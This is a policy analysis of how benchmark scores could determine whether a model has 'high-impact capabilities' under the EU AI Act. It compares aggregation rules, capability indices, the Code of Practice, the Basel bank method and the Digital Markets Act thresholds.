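Test conditions seem to have mattered less, at least for the gaps between models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* noted that the official ARC-AGI-2 scores were about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, while CAISI reported 63% and 79%. Both of CAISI's scores are about six points lower, so the gap between the models is unchanged. CAISI averages the results differently from the test's owner. It also says its SWE-bench scores tend to be low, probably because of its prompts, agent software and limits on how much text a model may process.

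Such differences matter when someone compares scores from different sources. A provider that compared its own ARC-AGI-2 result with CAISI's figure for a rival could gain six points without having a better model. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA-diamond result.

The combining rule explains little of the disagreement. The next table applies three rules to CAISI's results.

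| Rule | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6's position between V4 Pro (0%) and GPT-5.5 (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine benchmarks | 72.1 | 76.9 | 86.6 | 33% |
| Average of five domains | 63.1 | 70.7 | 83.1 | 38% |
| CAISI's scale | 800 | 999 | 1260 | 43% |

The order is the same each time. Counting the benchmarks each model wins comes closest to reversing it, because V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine, three of them in mathematics.

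CAISI's published margin of error for V4 Pro is ±28 points. If GPT-5 is also at about 800, the frontier gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that rate, the margin equals about half a month of progress. Choosing different benchmarks can move the estimate by six months, and this kind of confidence interval does not cover that uncertainty.

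### Criticisms of the single figure

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that treating the gap as a single "distance" hides which capabilities the models have. V4 Pro, for example, is level with the leaders in school competition mathematics but far behind in hacking. In a separate article for Interconnects AI, Lambert explains that he stopped averaging across tests when presenting his own institute's models because an average can hide one very different result. He also suspects that the Artificial Analysis index makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are, though he sees no obvious way to improve it.

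Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) object in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data differ from human test data. This statistical objection applies to Epoch as well as CAISI.

Government assessments also differ on the trend. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, summarise CAISI's result as a widening gap. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the gap is narrowing, and put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

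CAISI does not appear to have replied to these criticisms. In May it promised a fuller account of its method, and its next report, in July, included a short appendix on how the agency fits the trend line.

Delay has also been a problem. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the government for months.

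### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese open-weight model, released on 16 June. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and in hacking to Opus 4.6, then four months old. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6.

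The two assessments used different sets of benchmarks, so the drop in the estimated lag from eight months to six does not by itself show that Chinese developers narrowed the gap. The GLM-5.2 report has no abstract reasoning domain, where V4 Pro had done badly, and it adds ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

The two models are also close on the tests they share. GLM-5.2 leads V4 Pro on six of the eight, mostly by one or two points. Its average over the four remaining domains is 69.5, compared with 67.3 for V4 Pro, and about four fifths of that lead comes from the hacking test for which V4 Pro's score is an estimate.

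CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. It tested the latest American models with their external safety filters switched off, because refusals would otherwise have lowered their scores. A regulator would have to decide whether to do the same before comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one.

In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the strongest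 models managed on about 20.

The assessment still places Kimi K3 on the overall hacking scale, using ExploitBench alone, and gives it a wider margin of error than the other models. That margin can't show how the model would have done on kinds of hacking it was not tested on. The same institution's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 changed within weeks, from 21% in the first report to 24% in the second.

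### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted arithmetic mean. In version 5.0.1, each of four categories has a quarter of the total weight.

| Category | Test | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business applications) | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions about long professional documents) | 5% |
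| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a command line) | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific tasks on a command line) | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (research problems in physics) | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), accuracy | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% |
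| General | HLE-Diamond (difficult academic questions) | 10% |

The benchmarks in the index vary widely in their number of questions. Solving one more of CritPt's 40 problems adds 0.25 points to the index, while one more correct answer among AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions adds about 0.003.

AA-Briefcase needs its own conversion because its results are Elo ratings, which are based on comparisons between models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 index points. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that effect. Because the range is fixed, the conversion does not depend on the weakest and strongest models in the pool, as min-max scaling does.

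Artificial Analysis also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so models added later don't change earlier models' totals. But outsiders can't always reproduce a total. Raschka (2026), who copies the scores into a gallery of open models, warns that the published rating may have changed since Artificial Analysis froze it.

The last component of AA-Omniscience, which measures hallucination, raises the question of what counts as capability. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on version 4.3 of the index. Its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). At a weight of 5%, that drop accounts for 2 of the 6 points. It is not obvious that a model comes closer to "high-impact capabilities" in the AI Act's sense by admitting ignorance more often, though this certainly makes it more useful.

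### New versions and changed ranks

The index changes often. Version 3.0 ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 by 73 to 70, according to Aigazine, and version 4.0 reversed their order. In June, version 4.1 lowered V4 Pro's score from 51.5 to 44 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 61.4 to 56, widening the gap between them from 9.9 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Under a rule requiring a score within 10 points of Opus 4.8, V4 Pro would have passed on 7 June and failed on 16 June.

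Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its index on 4 September. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but that the frontier was now moving too fast to wait. The company dropped GPQA-diamond, one of the four tests in Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula, because the leading models had saturated it. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, to make the index harder to game.

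Claude Fable 5.1 led version 4.2 of the index, with GPT-6 Astra second. Within days, version 4.3 replaced two tests, which together made up 15% of the index, and the two models tied at 53. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra scored higher on both new tests. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against Fable's 52.0%, a lead worth 0.7 index points. Fable remained ahead on office projects and scientific programming. The category weights stayed the same, so replacing two tests was enough to end Fable's sole lead.

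There were good reasons for each of these updates, and a regulator would face the same pressure to update. But a provider's legal duties would then change along with the ranking, and the provider would want to know who chose the date.

Epoch's index also changes, but less, because Epoch adds benchmarks and recalculates scores instead of replacing the whole set. The index used 41 benchmarks in June, according to Epoch AI. That month ProPakistani (2026) reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, recalculation had raised them to 162.5 and 161.7. The gap between them hardly changed, which is an argument for measuring a model's distance from the leader instead of setting a fixed score.

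### Which models would pass in late 2026

In November Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third. Artificial Analysis (2026) described Neon as only slightly ahead of its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon. Neither these three models nor Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro appear to have published scores on both the Artificial Analysis and Epoch indices. The most recent useful overlap is from September, shortly after GPT-6 Astra came out.

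The next table shows which of those models are within a fixed distance of the leader. On Epoch's index, the limit is 7 points, or six months of progress. The closest equivalent on the Artificial Analysis index is about 12 points, estimated from a straight line fitted to the eight models with exact scores on both indices. The Epoch scores for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are rounded figures reported by Lee.

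| Model | Epoch | Within 7 points? | Artificial Analysis 4.3 | Within 12 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | Yes | 53 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Yes | 53 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Yes | 50 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | Yes | 51 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | Yes | 47 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | No | 42 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | No | At least 42 | Yes |
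| GPT-5.6 Luna | 156.2 | No | 38 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | No | 36 | No |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | No | – | – |

The indices agree on seven of the nine models that have both scores. They disagree on GPT-5.6 Terra, which misses Epoch's line by about 0.1 points, and on Kimi K3. Epoch's 90% intervals for both models extend above the line, so either could be above it. The intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 extend slightly below it. Of the models with a published interval, only Fable 5 is clearly above the line, and Luna, DeepSeek and Mistral are clearly below it. These comparisons don't yet allow for uncertainty about the leader's own score.

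The choice of limit is as debatable as the choice of index. Cutting the limit from six months to four would put the threshold on Epoch's index at about 161.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol would fail. On the Artificial Analysis index, a limit of 10 points instead of 12 would exclude Terra.

Mistral's newer model, Mistral Large 4, scored 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index in Raschka's snapshot of 2 November. That score can't go in the table, which uses a different version of the index. The model's category scores range from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work, so its distance from the leader would depend heavily on the weight given to science.

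By December, some of the older models would probably no longer pass. Epoch's trend line, extended beyond the data, reaches 168.8 on 3 December. If the leading model had that score, the six-month line would be at 161.8. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would then fail with the same scores that let them pass in September, and Fable 5 would pass by less than a point.

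## How other rules turn several measurements into one legal status

Like the AI Act, other rules attach duties to a comparison of several measurements. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses one-by-one comparisons of benchmark scores to determine which models qualify for lighter duties. The Basel Committee, an international body of central banks and bank supervisors, averages 13 indicators to identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets separate thresholds for online platforms, and a company that meets all of them is a "gatekeeper" unless it can show otherwise.

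### The Code of Practice: no score above the reference model's

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) is a voluntary guide that providers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to models that already have systemic risk. Some of the chapter's duties become lighter if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Providers make this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

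Under Appendix 2.1, a model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the AI Office has received the report.
- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models.
- Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

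Under Appendix 2.2, the new model must then meet three more:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's.
- No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards could materially raise the risk.

The condition on scores is met when the reference model weakly Pareto-dominates the new one. Of the invented profiles used earlier, Model B would meet this condition and Model A would not. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, 17 of the 32 models trail GPT-4o on all four benchmarks, so they would also meet it.

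A provider whose model qualifies for a given risk does not have to bring in independent evaluators to test it for that risk, or give them free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider also does not have to update its report every six months or publish a summary of it. The provider must still assess the model itself, keep its risks acceptable and report serious incidents.

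Dominance suits this purpose because passing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than failing a harmless one. The dangerous model loses outside scrutiny, while the harmless model's provider only keeps duties it would have had anyway.

### How much margin the Code allows

The Code gives no figure for a "negligible" margin. It lets providers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, but requires them to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". An invented example with three hacking tests shows that these instructions can conflict.

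| Per cent solved (invented) | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 42 | 60 | 35 | 45.7 |
| New model | 30 | 55 | 36 | 40.3 |

The new model is weaker on average but one point ahead on the third test. If that test has 200 tasks, one point equals two tasks, and the score has a sampling error of about 3.4 points. The provider could therefore call the lead negligible. But if it added three points to each of the new model's scores as a safety margin, the third score would become 39 and the model would clearly fail. The same uncertainty can therefore support either result. The stricter reading seems to fit the purpose of a safety margin better, but the Code lets the provider choose the size of the margin.

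The provider also chooses the benchmarks, which must be relevant, up to date and properly run. It has a reason to choose few, because each extra test gives the new model another chance to score higher. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeats the phrase "negligible margin of error" without putting a number on it. The template lists possible tests for each risk, such as Cybench for hacking, but warns that benchmark scores are not a clear measure of a model's capacity for real-world harm. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) argue that the established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks in the Code.

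Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting of the Code, according to the European Commission, with more than 1,400 participants. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but the reference model can change sooner. If it loses its status, a provider relying on it has six months to find another or take on the full duties. A small tolerance could also let the standard drift, since Appendix 2.1 does not expressly stop a provider from using a model that qualified under the tolerance as the next reference.

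Outsiders may learn little about how providers handle close cases. In its report to the AI Office, the provider justifies its use of the provision, but it does not have to publish a summary of that report if the model qualifies.

Commitment 6 of the chapter also compares capabilities, but it has no rule for combining them. A provider need not apply the chapter's security measures to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Suppose a model is worse than a downloadable model on average but better at hacking. It is inferior under an averaging rule but not under a dominance rule. The dominance reading makes more sense here, because someone who stole the model would gain a hacking capability that was not already public.

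The Code's test would be hard to transfer to a frontier finding. A provider normally compares a new model with one of its own, whose design and safeguards it knows, and the scores are only one of three conditions. A regulator comparing models from rival companies would have much less information besides the scores. Reversing the test, so that every model that is not dominated counts as a match, would produce the very lenient rule discussed in the section on dominance.

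### The Basel method: a weighted average of market shares

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (version effective from January 2021) sets out the method for identifying these banks, known as G-SIBs, which must hold extra capital. The method gives each of five categories a weight of 20%, and in four of them it divides that weight equally among the indicators.

| Category | Indicators | Score of an invented bank |
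|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 100 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims abroad; liabilities abroad | 200 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and liabilities within the financial system; securities outstanding | 120 |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody; payments; underwriting; trading volume | 65 |
| Complexity | Derivatives traded outside exchanges; assets that are hard to value ("Level 3"); certain securities holdings | 166.7 |
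| **Average** | | **130.3** |

In the substitutability category, custody and payments each have a weight of 6.67%, and underwriting and trading volume 3.33%.

A bank's score on an indicator is its share of the total for all banks in the sample, multiplied by 10,000. A bank with 3% of all exposures scores 300 for size. The Committee averages the indicators within each category, averages the five categories, and rounds to the nearest whole number. The invented bank gets 130, which is the cut-off, so it enters the lowest group, or "bucket", and must hold additional capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. This surcharge rises to 1.5% at 230, 2% at 330 and 2.5% at 430.

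This is an arithmetic mean, so a bank can be small in one category and still qualify because of another. The Committee has limited this for only one category, substitutability. In 2013 it found that this category influenced the results more than it had intended for banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody, so it capped the category's score at 500. A bank that scored 900 there would lose 80 points from its total, most of a bucket. As with the composite indices that Paruolo and colleagues studied, equal weights had not produced the influence the designers wanted. The Committee hoped to remove the cap at a later review, but its page with the current thresholds, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, still includes it.

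The cut-off has stayed at 130 since the Committee set it using data from the end of 2012. Because scores are shares, the amount of business that a score of 130 represents has grown. In 2013 the banks in the sample had exposures of €66.3 trillion, and 1.3% of that was about €860 billion. By the end of 2024 the total was €112.3 trillion, and 1.3% of it was €1.46 trillion. This amount adjusts to the size of the banking sector without anyone revising the cut-off, and a test based on "the most advanced" models also needs to adjust without revision.

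The drawback is that each bank's score depends on the other banks' figures, so if one bank corrects its figures, every score changes. Exchange rates also affect the scores, because the Committee converts all amounts into euros. In Yicai Global's *China's ICBC Gets Global Systematically Important Bank Upgrade*, an analyst at Fitch Bohua says that exchange rates helped raise Chinese banks' scores in 2025.

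### Supervisors' judgment and year-end adjustments

Supervisors can add a bank that scores below the cut-off or propose a different bucket, but the Basel Committee wants such cases to be rare. Supervisors must support their proposals with documented, verifiable evidence, and they may consider only the damage a bank's failure would cause, not how likely it is to fail. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, while the reverse is true for other authorities. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, makes the final decision with national authorities, in consultation with the Committee.

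In practice the list is stable. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) has the same 29 banks as the year before, though some changed buckets. The 2026 list also has the same 29, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). BNP Paribas moved up from the second bucket to the third, and Japan's MUFG moved down from the second to the first.

The best-documented problem at the cut-off is "window-dressing", in which banks shrink their indicators just before the reporting date. The method relies mainly on year-end figures, so a bank can reduce its positions in December and rebuild them in January. The invented bank in the table holds 2% of the sample's derivatives by face value, or about €14.3 trillion. If it closed a little over 6% of them in December, its average would fall below 129.5 and its score would round to 129, which is below the cut-off.

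*Is Window Dressing By Banks Systemically Important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) tracked EU banks' scores around reporting dates to look for window dressing. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, a later study by Naylor, Corrias and Welz for the Basel Committee, presents causal evidence that the rules encourage it. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Committee found sizeable adjustments around year-end, particularly in derivatives.

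In March 2024 the Basel Committee called window-dressing by banks "unacceptable" and proposed that banks report averages over the whole year (*Global systemically important banks*, 2024). The trade group GFMA, in a joint response with two other industry bodies, referred to "perceived" window-dressing and asked that countries settle their approach to averaging only after the Committee had finished its work.

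The Committee reviews the method, including the cut-off, every three years. It publishes the thresholds and the totals for each indicator, and large banks must publish their own 13 figures. Each of these banks can therefore calculate its score and see how a business decision would change it. This openness makes the rule predictable, but it also helps banks aim for a score of 129. An AI provider that wanted to stay below a published cut-off could do the same.

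### Why bank indicators differ from test scores

Bank indicators are reported quantities, so they have no sampling error, though a bank may misreport its exposures. A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of questions, and rerunning the benchmark can give a different score for the same model.

Bank indicators can also be added up. If two banks merge, the new bank's payments are roughly the sum of theirs, so it makes sense to say that it handles 4% of the total. A bank with a smaller share is less important to the system. But a model's share of total test scores doesn't measure its capability. If ten models each score 80%, each has a tenth of the total score. If ten more models with the same score come out, each has a twentieth, although none has become less capable.

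Averaging over the year would not solve the AI version of window-dressing either. A bank that shrinks its balance sheet all year loses business, but an AI provider could submit weak test results all year while selling the model at full strength. Independent testing is a closer equivalent to supervision than averaging is.

### The Digital Markets Act: every threshold, then a chance to rebut

The Digital Markets Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/1925, imposes duties on companies that control important online services such as search engines, app stores and social networks. Under Article 3(1), a company is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the internal market, its service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and its position is entrenched and durable, or soon will be. Article 3(2) sets numerical thresholds for each of these three criteria. The next table applies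 the thresholds adopted in 2022 to an invented company.

| Quality | Threshold | Invented company | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, **or** average market value of €75 billion in the last year | €6 billion; €90 billion | Yes |
| Impact | The same service in at least three member states | 12 | Yes |
| Gateway | 45 million monthly end users in the EU | 80 million | Yes |
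| Gateway | 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | 9,600 | No |
| Durability | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three years | No | No |

The law does not presume that this company is a gatekeeper, because it has too few business users. Its market value is 1.2 times the threshold, its number of member states 4 times, its end users 1.8 times and its business users 0.96 times. The ratios average almost 2, but a high ratio cannot offset a low one under this rule. In the terms used earlier, it is a counting rule with k = n, except that a company can meet the first threshold in either of two ways.

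Under Article 3(8), the Commission can investigate and designate a company that has the three qualities even if it does not meet every numerical threshold. In April 2024 it designated Apple's iPadOS, which had about eleven times the required number of business users but slightly too few end users.

A company that meets every threshold can argue that, exceptionally, it lacks the qualities it is presumed to have. The Commission may reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, and its guidelines on the AI Act use almost the same phrase for contesting the computation threshold. In February 2024 the Commission accepted such arguments and decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, although all four had met the thresholds.

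The European Parliament and the Council set the figures, and the choice was partly political. The Commission had proposed €6.5 billion and €65 billion, and the legislators raised both. Only new legislation can change the figures. The Commission can use a delegated act to adjust how companies count users, but not the number of users required. It must review each designation at least every three years. The AI Act is more flexible because Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds.

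### Disputes at the gatekeeper thresholds

Several disputes have been about what to count. Apple argued that Safari was three separate browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version was large enough to meet the thresholds. The Commission treated them as one. The Act also forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay below the thresholds.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fell below the threshold for turnover in the EU but exceeded the one for market value. It objected that this value came mainly from its business in China, but the EU's General Court dismissed its challenge in July 2024. A rule that accepts either of two measurements can thus apply to a company because of the measurement that is the weaker indicator of its position in Europe.

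A small change can also end a designation. In April 2025 the Commission removed Facebook Marketplace from the list because it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024.

Each threshold in the Digital Markets Act is evidence of a separate quality in the legal definition, which is a reason to require all of them. The AI Act has one comparison, "match or exceed", and does not divide capability into parts, so a regulator that required parity on benchmarks in science, programming and mathematics would first have to justify treating each subject as essential.

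The thresholds are also absolute. The threshold of 45 million users stays the same when a competitor grows, whereas the AI Act's threshold moves with the leading models. The three-year condition, which filters out companies with brief success, would be unworkable under a moving threshold because a frontier model can lose its lead within weeks.

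## How each rule fits the Act's wording and procedures

Any rule for combining scores must start from the phrase in Article 3(64), "capabilities that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in" the most advanced general-purpose models. This could mean matching or exceeding those models overall, on every capability, or on only some capabilities.

### Three readings of "match or exceed"

If the phrase compares overall levels, the natural rule is an average, a composite index or an estimate of latent ability. The best argument for this reading is that Article 51(2) already presumes high-impact capabilities from training computation alone, and a single number can only approximate something that has an overall level. Under Recital 111, benchmarks should also predict "generality". The European Commission's guidelines refer to the "level of capabilities" beyond which a model is among the most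 advanced.

The best argument against using a weighted average is that systemic risk can come from a single ability, such as finding software flaws, and an average can hide that ability. The Commission would also have to choose the weights with little guidance from the legislators.

If the Act compares every capability, a model must equal the reference model on every benchmark. This is the most literal reading, since "capabilities" is plural on both sides of the comparison, and it needs no weights. But a provider could avoid the finding by keeping its model weak in one capability or by having it underperform on one test. In the JRC trial, the two strongest models, o3-mini and o1-preview, don't match each other on all four benchmarks, so neither would qualify if the other were the reference model. EU courts tend to avoid interpretations that leave a provision with little practical effect,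 which counts against this rule.

If a model has to match the frontier on only some capabilities, the finding needs a counting rule. In favour of this reading, the definition uses the word "capabilities" without "all" before it, and a model can equal the frontier in most fields while trailing in one. But the definition doesn't specify how many capabilities are enough, and in the JRC trial, lowering the requirement from three benchmarks to two admits four more models. Counting fields of capability instead of benchmarks would make the number a little less arbitrary, because a third programming test would not raise the count.

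The most lenient version would require a match on just one capability. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) shows why someone might want such a rule. It argues that ESM3, a specialised biology model, meets many of the criteria the Act associates with systemic risk, including lower barriers to weapons development. But a model must first be general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language, images or video as a sign of this, and exclude models that can only play chess or predict the weather. The paper describes the Act as ambiguous about biological models. For ordinary language models, the one-capability rule would make "most advanced" almost meaningless, because in the JRC trial it would admit at least one model from each of the eight developers.

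The overall reading seems to fit the rest of the Act best. It would miss some dangerous specialist models, but the Commission could still use Article 51(1)(b) to designate those that are general-purpose models.

### Which model sets the line

Every reading also needs a reference. The next table shows six invented models tested in three fields.

| Per cent correct (invented) | Science | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
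|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Q | 78 | 88 | 77 | 81 |
| S | 76 | 72 | 89 | 79 |
| T | 74 | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| U | 70 | 66 | 71 | 69 |
| V | 55 | 50 | 48 | 51 |

With averages, four ways of drawing the line give four different classes.

| Where the line goes | Average needed | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in each field | 89 | None |
| Single leader | 81 | Q |
| Weakest member of the leading group (P, Q and S) | 79 | P, Q, S |
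| Above the widest gap | 69 | P, Q, S, T, U |

The best scores in the three fields are 90, 88 and 89, and each comes from a different model. A line set at these scores describes a model that nobody has built, although someone could argue that the scores, taken together, are literally the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" models.

A single-leader rule fits the superlative "most advanced", but not the plural "models". In the example, it would exclude P, which is one point behind. The European Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst" the most advanced models, which suggests a group.

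If the rule compares a model with a group, the regulator has to decide which models belong to the group. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the authority. A rule based on distance from the leading model could help. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes "frontier-connected" thresholds for training computation. For example, a regulator could identify the largest model at the start of a quarter, then apply extra duties to every new model that quarter that used at least a tenth as much computation. The equivalent threshold for capability would be a fixed number of index points below the leader, reset every quarter.

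It would be hard to say that a model several months behind the leader "matches" it, so a distance rule is easier to defend as a definition of the leading group. A candidate must then match the weakest model in that group, with no further allowance except for measurement error.

"Weakest member" has a clear meaning only on a single scale. S has the lowest average of the three leaders, but P scores below it in programming and Q scores below it in mathematics. A regulator that wanted to compare every capability could instead use the group's lowest score in each field, which gives 76, 70 and 77. All three leaders automatically pass that test. A model with exactly those scores would also pass, even though it would not outscore any leader in any field.

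Drawing the line at a gap leaves few models close to it, so small errors rarely change a verdict. In the example, the widest gap is the 18 points between U and V, but a line there admits five of the six models. The 7-point gap between S and T looks more sensible, but choosing it requires a prior idea of how large the group should be. New models can also fill a gap. One with an average of 76 would split the gap between S and T into gaps of 3 and 4 points. Among the nine highest-scoring models in the September comparison of indices, no gap on Epoch's index was wider than 2.2 points, or about two months of progress.

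The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer's unreleased prototype therefore probably can't set the line, however capable it is.

### A provider judging its own model

A provider deciding whether to notify the European Commission currently has to estimate only its model's training computation. If the Commission added benchmarks through a delegated act, providers might also have to judge their test results. They would then need a rule they could apply themselves, because under the guidelines the Commission can designate a model whose provider wrongly failed to notify, and it can fine the provider.

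A published weighted average with a fixed threshold meets that need. Under the formula from Hobbhahn and colleagues, a provider needs only to enter its own model's scores. Win rates, Borda counts and an unfrozen version of Epoch's index are less suitable because they depend on other models' results.

An average is also easier to forecast, which matters when notification is due before training ends. Suppose a provider forecasts four benchmark scores, each with an independent error of 3 points. The error of the average is 1.5 points. If a rule instead requires a match on all four, one bad forecast can make the provider's prediction wrong. Providers can plan computation in advance, but even there Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) ask for more clarity on how certain a provider must be that it will cross the threshold, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*.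 They propose that providers notify when they commit the resources for pre-training, the long first stage of training. Benchmark forecasts would be least reliable at that point.

The regulator would have to specify the scoring method as well as the weights. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes when it tested what the model could do. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, refuses 15 and fails 25 (invented figures). Its score is 75% if refusals count as successes and 60% if they count as failures. Counting refusals as successes is the cautious choice for a safety test, but a provider that wanted to avoid classification would prefer to count them as failures. Martino Lena argues that providers still partly decide for themselves what "frontier" means, and wants the AI Office to maintain a public list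 of the points where they make such choices.

### A provider contesting the presumption

Here the provider bears the burden of proof, and the standard is high. The strongest benchmark evidence is that a reference model dominates the provider's model, meaning it scores at least as high on every benchmark and higher on at least one. In the JRC trial, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trails GPT-4o by 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro, 8.0 on GPQA-diamond, 2.4 on MATH-level-5 and 7.3 on HumanEval. If GPT-4o were the reference model, the Commission could question the choice of benchmarks or the quality of the test runs, but it could not reverse the result by combining the scores differently.

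This evidence is stronger when the deficits are larger than the sampling error on at least most benchmarks, which Model B's one-point deficits in the invented profiles are not. It is also stronger when the weakest member of the leading group dominates the model, because a model that trails the overall leader on every benchmark could still belong to that group.

A mixed profile makes a much weaker rebuttal. Mistral Large falls short of GPT-4o under some reasonable weights and matches it under others, so Mistral, which would bear the burden of proof, would probably lose.

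The Commission could also accept a rebuttal for some models that GPT-4o does not dominate, if it published limits on the weights in advance. In the JRC trial, six such models have a lower weighted average than GPT-4o whenever each weight is between 15% and 35%.

Article 52 also lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risk even though it matches the frontier. This supports how *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act, with high-impact capabilities being necessary but not sufficient for classification. Otherwise, the paper argues, a leading model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky. The European Commission accepts that a model may match the frontier without presenting systemic risk, but it refuses to consider mitigations, which rules out most arguments about safeguards. The capability comparison will therefore probably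 decide most disputes.

A provider whose rebuttal succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. The Commission treats a provider's later training of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an update that closed the gaps could bring the model back into the class.

### The Commission designating a model

When the Commission designates a model, the burden of justification shifts to the Commission. A mixed profile is then weak evidence for its decision. The strongest benchmark evidence would be that the model equals or beats the reference model under every reasonable set of weights.

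The Commission can consider more than benchmarks. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria in Annex XIII, which suggests judgement more than a formula. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, these criteria include the number of users and the training computation, which the Commission can also estimate from the cost, duration or energy use of training. A model with mixed benchmark scores but a very large number of users could therefore still qualify.

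The Commission can also obtain its own test results. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex sets out how the Commission can require access to a model for evaluation, including the technical means and the deadline. The Commission would then rely less on test results from a provider that benefits from low scores.

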